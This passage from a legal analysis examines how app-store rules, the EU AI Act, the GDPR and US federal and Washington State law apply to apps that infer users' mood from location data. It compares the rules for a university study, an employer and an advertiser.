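Apple and Google have their own rules, and can remove an app without proving harm in court. Under Apple's review guidelines, apps must get explicit consent and give a clear visual or audible signal when they record user activity. Apple also bars apps from secretly building a profile of a user from collected data, and covert mood inference fits that description well. Apple does not let developers use data from health research, or from its health and fitness features, for advertising.

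Apple's App Store guidelines require apps for health research on people to have approval from an independent ethics board. Developers must also obtain consent that explains the study's purpose, length, risks and handling of data. These requirements can be stricter than American research rules, which may allow an ethics board to approve a study that withholds its purpose. A researcher who distributed that study's app through Apple's store would seem to break the guidelines.

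Google's Play Store rules require an app to show users a clear notice inside the app, then get their consent, if it collects or uses their data in ways they would not reasonably expect. Few people expect a torch app or a game to estimate their mood.

Like the stores' privacy declarations, these rules are hard to enforce on a developer's own servers, so they work best against apps whose violations can be seen on the phone.

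### One app, three users

Suppose an app estimates low mood from location alone, using the entropy measure from the worked example. A university, an employer and an advertiser each want to use it in the EU and the United States.

| | University study | Employer | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt as research | Not banned, on the Commission's reading | No duty to inform |
| GDPR | Explicit consent, or a national research law | Consent rarely valid | Explicit consent |
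| US federal law | Research rules, if they apply | Limits on medical examinations | FTC, if the practice is deceptive or unfair |
| Washington State | Exempt if it follows the research rules | Employees not covered | Consent, and authorisation for any sale |

The hardest question for the university is what it may leave out when it describes the study to participants. In Europe it would have to tell them that it estimates their mood, because it collects the data directly from them. In the United States, an ethics board could in principle let it withhold this, though the conditions are difficult to meet. HIPAA would apply only if a hospital or its staff ran the study as part of care. If the university later used the app to find students who need counselling, the research exemption would no longer apply. On the Commission's reading, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education would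 still not apply, because location data is not biometric.

Employers benefit most from the narrow definition of biometric data. They are banned from inferring an employee's sadness from a webcam, but inferring it from a work phone's location appears to fall outside the ban. A system whose results were used to monitor or evaluate staff would probably count as high-risk under the separate employment heading, with duties that start in December 2027. The GDPR is the stronger barrier today. Employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, so their consent is unlikely to be valid, and an employer would struggle to show that it needs estimates of depression to meet its legal obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the AI Act's bans may still be illegal under the GDPR.

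In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only when they are job-related and necessary for the business. A test designed to reveal depression can count as a medical examination, but it is uncertain whether a mood score based on phone location data would. An employee would also have to know about the score to challenge it.

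The rules for advertisers vary the most from place to place. In the EU, an advertiser needs explicit consent to estimate depression. Even with consent, the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms such as social networks from showing advertisements chosen by profiling people with special categories of data. An ordinary weather app is not a platform in this sense, so the Act would not stop it from doing the same with consent. In Washington State, the advertiser needs consent to collect the inferred data, and its suppliers need a signed authorisation before they sell the data. In a state with no comparable law, a company that makes no false promises may be able to estimate low mood from location and sell advertising based on that estimate, unless the FTC can show that the practice is unfair.
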